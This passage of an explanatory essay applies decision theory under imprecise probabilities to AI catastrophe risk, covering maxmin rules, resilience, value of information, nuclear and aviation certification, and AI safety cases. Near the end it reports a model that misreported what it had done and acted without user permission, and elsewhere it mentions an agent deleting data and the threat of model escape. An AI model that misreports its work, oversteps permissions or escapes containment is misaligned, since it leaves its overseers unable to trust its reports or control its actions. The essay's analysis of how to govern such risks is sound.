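Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989) gave a mathematical foundation to the rule that Sahlin and Weirich defended against Elga, which is to choose the option with the best worst case. Economists call this rule maxmin expected utility. The usual theory of rational choice assumes that mixing two options with the same third option never changes which is better. Gilboa and Schmeidler assume this only when the third option has a certain result. They also assume uncertainty aversion, which means that someone indifferent between two uncertain bets would be at least as happy to let a fair coin choose between them. In Ellsberg's urn, a bet on blue might have no chance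 of winning, and so might a bet on yellow, but choosing the colour by a coin toss gives exactly a one-in-three chance of winning.

Under maxmin, the person in the example compares the losses at 25% and chooses the full safeguard. The rule's main drawback is that only the highest probability in the range affects the choice. A range of 0.1% to 25% leads to the same choice as a range of 24% to 25%, and in both cases the person would give up as much as 12.5% of everything at stake to have the safeguard. Including one more theory that puts the risk at 90% would raise that limit to 45%. As the puzzle with the painted coin showed, the rule can also make people give something up to avoid information. Under the opposite rule, maximax, the person would consider only the best case and do nothing.

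The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a more permissive rule, E-admissibility, under which people may choose any option that is best for at least one probability in their range. Doing nothing is best below 2% and the full safeguard is best above it, so both are permissible. The compromise is never best, so the rule excludes it. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares these rules with several others, including maximality. Maximality excludes an option only if a single rival beats it at every probability in the range. It would allow the compromise, because the compromise beats the full safeguard below 1.6% and doing nothing above 2.4%.

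E-admissibility does not settle whether the government should require the safeguard here. Levi allowed a second rule for such cases, such as comparing worst cases, but then the decision again depends on the top of the range. A government that chose arbitrarily could require the safeguard one year and drop the requirement the next, after companies had paid for it, and both decisions would have been permissible.

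Better evidence can make the further rule unnecessary, but only if it moves the whole range to one side of 2%. A range of 3% to 20% is enough to decide, while the narrower range of 0.5% to 5% still requires the rule.

### Measures that pay whatever the probability

A sceptic who rejects both the single number and the range can look for measures that are worth having anyway. If the safeguard also brings ordinary benefits worth b, it pays when:

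p > (1% − b) / ½

If the safeguard's ordinary benefits are 0.9%, the threshold falls from 2% to 0.2%. If they are 0.95%, it falls to 0.1%, so nobody whose estimate lies in the range has reason to object to the safeguard. If they exceed 1%, the safeguard is worthwhile even if a catastrophe is impossible. Better software security could be such a measure, because it would also prevent ordinary crime. The sceptic still needs to estimate these ordinary benefits, but can do so from police and insurers' records.

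Planners who prepare for climate change use robust decision making. They test each option against many possible futures and look for one that does acceptably across them, instead of one that is best on average. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, researchers have barely tested whether such methods suit decisions about advanced AI. The review also casts doubt on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because it works poorly when uncertainty is high or harms are hard to price.

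In AI policy, the sceptics' usual proposal is resilience, which RAND (2026) defines as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call for a broad portfolio of defences in which aligning AI systems is only one part, and describe resilience as the most neglected. RAND also recommends making resilience the central goal of policy, because leading experts disagree strongly about AI's future. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay in AI as Normal Technology, argues that governments can build resilience through ordinary policymaking, but acknowledges that they have been reluctant to fund it. It warns that governments that don't build resilience may later have to restrict AI models, which it describes as more onerous and less effective.

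The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to societal resilience, but the term is so broad that it can be hard to say what a government would be buying. ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* reports that more than 50 experts couldn't agree on a definition. For a backup team it meant restoring a system after an AI agent had deleted something, and for a governance team it meant having proof to show regulators.

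Resilience also helps most with disasters that some people survive. Some measures against extinction might have few ordinary benefits, and a sceptic who rejects them acts just like someone who thinks the probability is below 2%. The sceptics' political argument about what a state may impose on its citizens can justify that choice, but it doesn't make the citizens any safer if the probability is actually 25%.

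### Unknown risk is neither low nor high

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can foresee AI's long-term effects, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press. He called existential risk from AI one distant possibility among many, and concluded that society should go ahead with AI. In his reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander argued that Cowen had made a mistake he named the safe uncertainty fallacy, which is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will turn out fine.

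Alexander imagines that astronomers see an alien starship 100 miles long approaching Earth. People would have no idea what it will do, but they wouldn't conclude that it is harmless. If they listed a hundred things the aliens might want, and only one was to kill everyone, that wouldn't make the chance 1%. They couldn't get a probability from past frequency either, because the answer would depend on which reference class they chose.

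He also objects to treating a lack of evidence as evidence of safety. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus could spread between people. Nobody had studied the question yet, but many people took the statement to mean that the virus couldn't spread that way.

Cowen's better argument was that destruction is easier to describe than a good outcome, so people who argue about the future for long enough will talk themselves into pessimism. This is a reason to distrust a 25% estimate reached through a long chain of argument. But it doesn't show that the right estimate is below 2%, which he would need to show to reject the safeguard.

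The opposite error is to treat an unknown risk as high. In the discussion of *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a LessWrong post, one side sees no reason to be more than 90% sure that AI will develop at a survivable pace. The other replies that a doomsday scenario needs several further assumptions, and that being logically possible doesn't make it likely. Overestimating a risk can lead to overspending, as with titotal's imaginary Ed, who guessed a 5% chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone. His guess would justify a safeguard that halved the risk and cost 1% of the damage from an eruption. At the scientific estimate of 1 in 14,000, he would be paying about 280 times what the safeguard was worth.

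The safeguard's effect is uncertain too, though people who appeal to the unknown tend to consider only uncertainty about the danger. If the safeguard is equally likely to halve the risk or do nothing, the threshold for adopting it rises from 2% to 4%. If it might make matters worse, the threshold is higher still. For example, a rule that kept powerful AI models from everyone could also keep them from the people who repair security flaws.

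### When more evidence is worth waiting for

Waiting is worthwhile only if the evidence could change the decision. Suppose a government gives a 10% chance to the 25% estimate being right and a 90% chance to the 0.1% estimate. Its overall probability of catastrophe is then about 2.6%, so it should buy the safeguard, which lowers the expected loss to 2.3% of what is at stake. If it could first find out which estimate was right, it would buy the safeguard only if that was the 25% estimate, and the expected loss would be 1.44%. Knowing which estimate is right is therefore worth about 0.86% of what is at stake, almost as much as the safeguard costs.

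It has to weigh this gain against the risk of going without the safeguard in the meantime. If the danger is spread evenly over 75 years, waiting one year adds a risk of only about 0.02%. If all of the danger falls in the next two years, the same wait adds about 0.6%, which cancels most of the gain.

Real studies don't give certain answers. A study that would raise an alarm 80% of the time in the dangerous case and 20% of the time in the safe one is worth about 0.45%. If it would instead raise an alarm 30% of the time in the dangerous case and still 20% in the safe one, the probability of catastrophe would be 2.3% even if the study raised no alarm. The government would then buy the safeguard whatever the result, so it shouldn't wait for the study.

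The same reasoning shows how strong evidence must be to change the decisions of the two groups in the 2023 study. Moving someone from 25% down to 2% takes evidence that is about 16 times as probable if no catastrophe is coming as if one is, and moving someone from 0.1% up to 2% takes evidence that is about 20 times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if none is. An event like the attack on Hugging Face, with a ratio of three to one, would change neither group's decision.

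When a decision about a single AI system depends on whether the estimated probability is below 2%, more testing can't change the decision if the lowest estimate that testing could produce is above 2%, like the 3.2% floor in the earlier example. If the floor is well below 2%, further testing may be worth the time.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, on hold in August 2026 while it used smaller runs to gather more evidence of alignment. This differs from the government's waiting in the example, because a model that nobody is training can't do anything dangerous in the meantime. The hold does delay OpenAI's research, which the company said had already suffered significant costs and delays from its stricter security.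 It also estimated that its new monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. The evidence from the smaller runs justifies the delay only if a dangerous model would look different in them. Even if it wouldn't, OpenAI gains time to improve its containment.

### Requirements that nobody can demonstrate

Aviation regulators have faced a similar problem for decades. No feasible amount of testing can show that an airliner's software meets the one-in-a-billion target, so they came to rely on how developers had built it. The standard for this, DO-178B, set stricter development practices for more critical software.

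In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit their criticism of this arrangement. They had paraphrased it as regulators demanding a very low failure probability, accepting that nobody could prove it, and then certifying the software by another method that was not sufficient. They agree that good practice is a sensible way to build software, but following it doesn't show that the software fails less than once in a billion hours. Twenty years after first making the argument, they still found little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices help, and nobody was recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" of a program turned out to be false.

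Meanwhile, the targets had become stricter. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had to fail no more than once in ten million demands. For a later British reactor design, the limit was once in a billion.

Littlewood and Strigini prefer to be open about what the evidence supports. A regulator can refuse to allow the system, allow it while admitting limited confidence that it meets the target, or set a weaker target, at least for the system's early life, and defend it as a political decision about acceptable risk. With 3,000 failure-free trials, for example, an assessor can claim with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a thousand uses. The public can then argue about whether that is good enough, which it can't do if the official claim is one in a billion.

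Some engineers whom Littlewood and Strigini respect conclude from these findings that people should stop estimating such probabilities, because they think the numbers make it tempting for people to deceive themselves. Others have used the same findings to defend certification by process, arguing that nobody can do better. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the two groups disagree about which practices lead to fewer accidents, which is itself a question about probability. They now put more weight on stating both the claimed failure rate and the confidence that the claim is true.

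British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The comparison with AI is imperfect but instructive. Spread evenly from 2023 to 2100, the sceptics' 0.1% is about 1 in 77,000 a year, which is too high to be broadly acceptable. The concerned group's 25% is about 1 in 270 a year, far above the upper limit. Under this rule, the two groups would agree that somebody should be reducing the risk, but disagree about whether to tolerate it in the meantime.

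### Thresholds and safety cases for AI

AI companies have mostly avoided limits of this kind. They usually use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise certain precautions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and one with Critical capability could open up new ones. OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys a High model and while it develops a Critical one. In August 2026, as its models neared the Critical level for hacking, the company began rewriting the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

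A company can apply a capability threshold without estimating the probability of catastrophe, because it only has to test what the model can do. But setting the threshold and deciding when a risk is small enough both depend on how probable the harm is, even if nobody writes the number down. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adds that a capability is only a stand-in for risk, which also depends on who has access to the model and what defences they would face.

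The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to add a safety margin for testing errors and for safeguards that fail, but according to the same review, companies often leave this margin out. The code also lets them describe a risk in words such as "moderate", which is hard to compare with a probability of 2%.

Many companies instead assess marginal risk, meaning how much a new model adds to existing risk. This comparison is much easier to make than an absolute estimate, but the baseline shifts with each release. If each model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the one before, the twentieth successor could be almost seven times as risky as the original, even though no single release looked alarming.

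*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The British nuclear industry began using safety cases in 1965. Some researchers want an AI safety case to argue that the probability of catastrophe during a model's deployment is below a stated limit. Anything that makes that probability hard to justify weakens the case. Others would make a narrower claim that testers can try to disprove directly, such as that a model can't escape from the computers it runs on. The narrower claim is easier to support, but it leaves out dangers that nobody has listed, and a long safety case can make people forget those dangers.

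OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed. This is close to the openness that Littlewood and Strigini asked for, although OpenAI continues to train models in the meantime. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safety cases as one of the company's new processes, along with a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and then to release. OpenAI relies on several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can limit the harm.

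OpenAI also needed no probability of catastrophe to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra in September. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a newsletter commentary, quotes press reports in which the company's head of safety systems gave two reasons: the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and it more often went ahead without asking the user's permission. Comparing the two models was enough for that decision, but it couldn't show whether GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released less than a month earlier, was safe enough itself.
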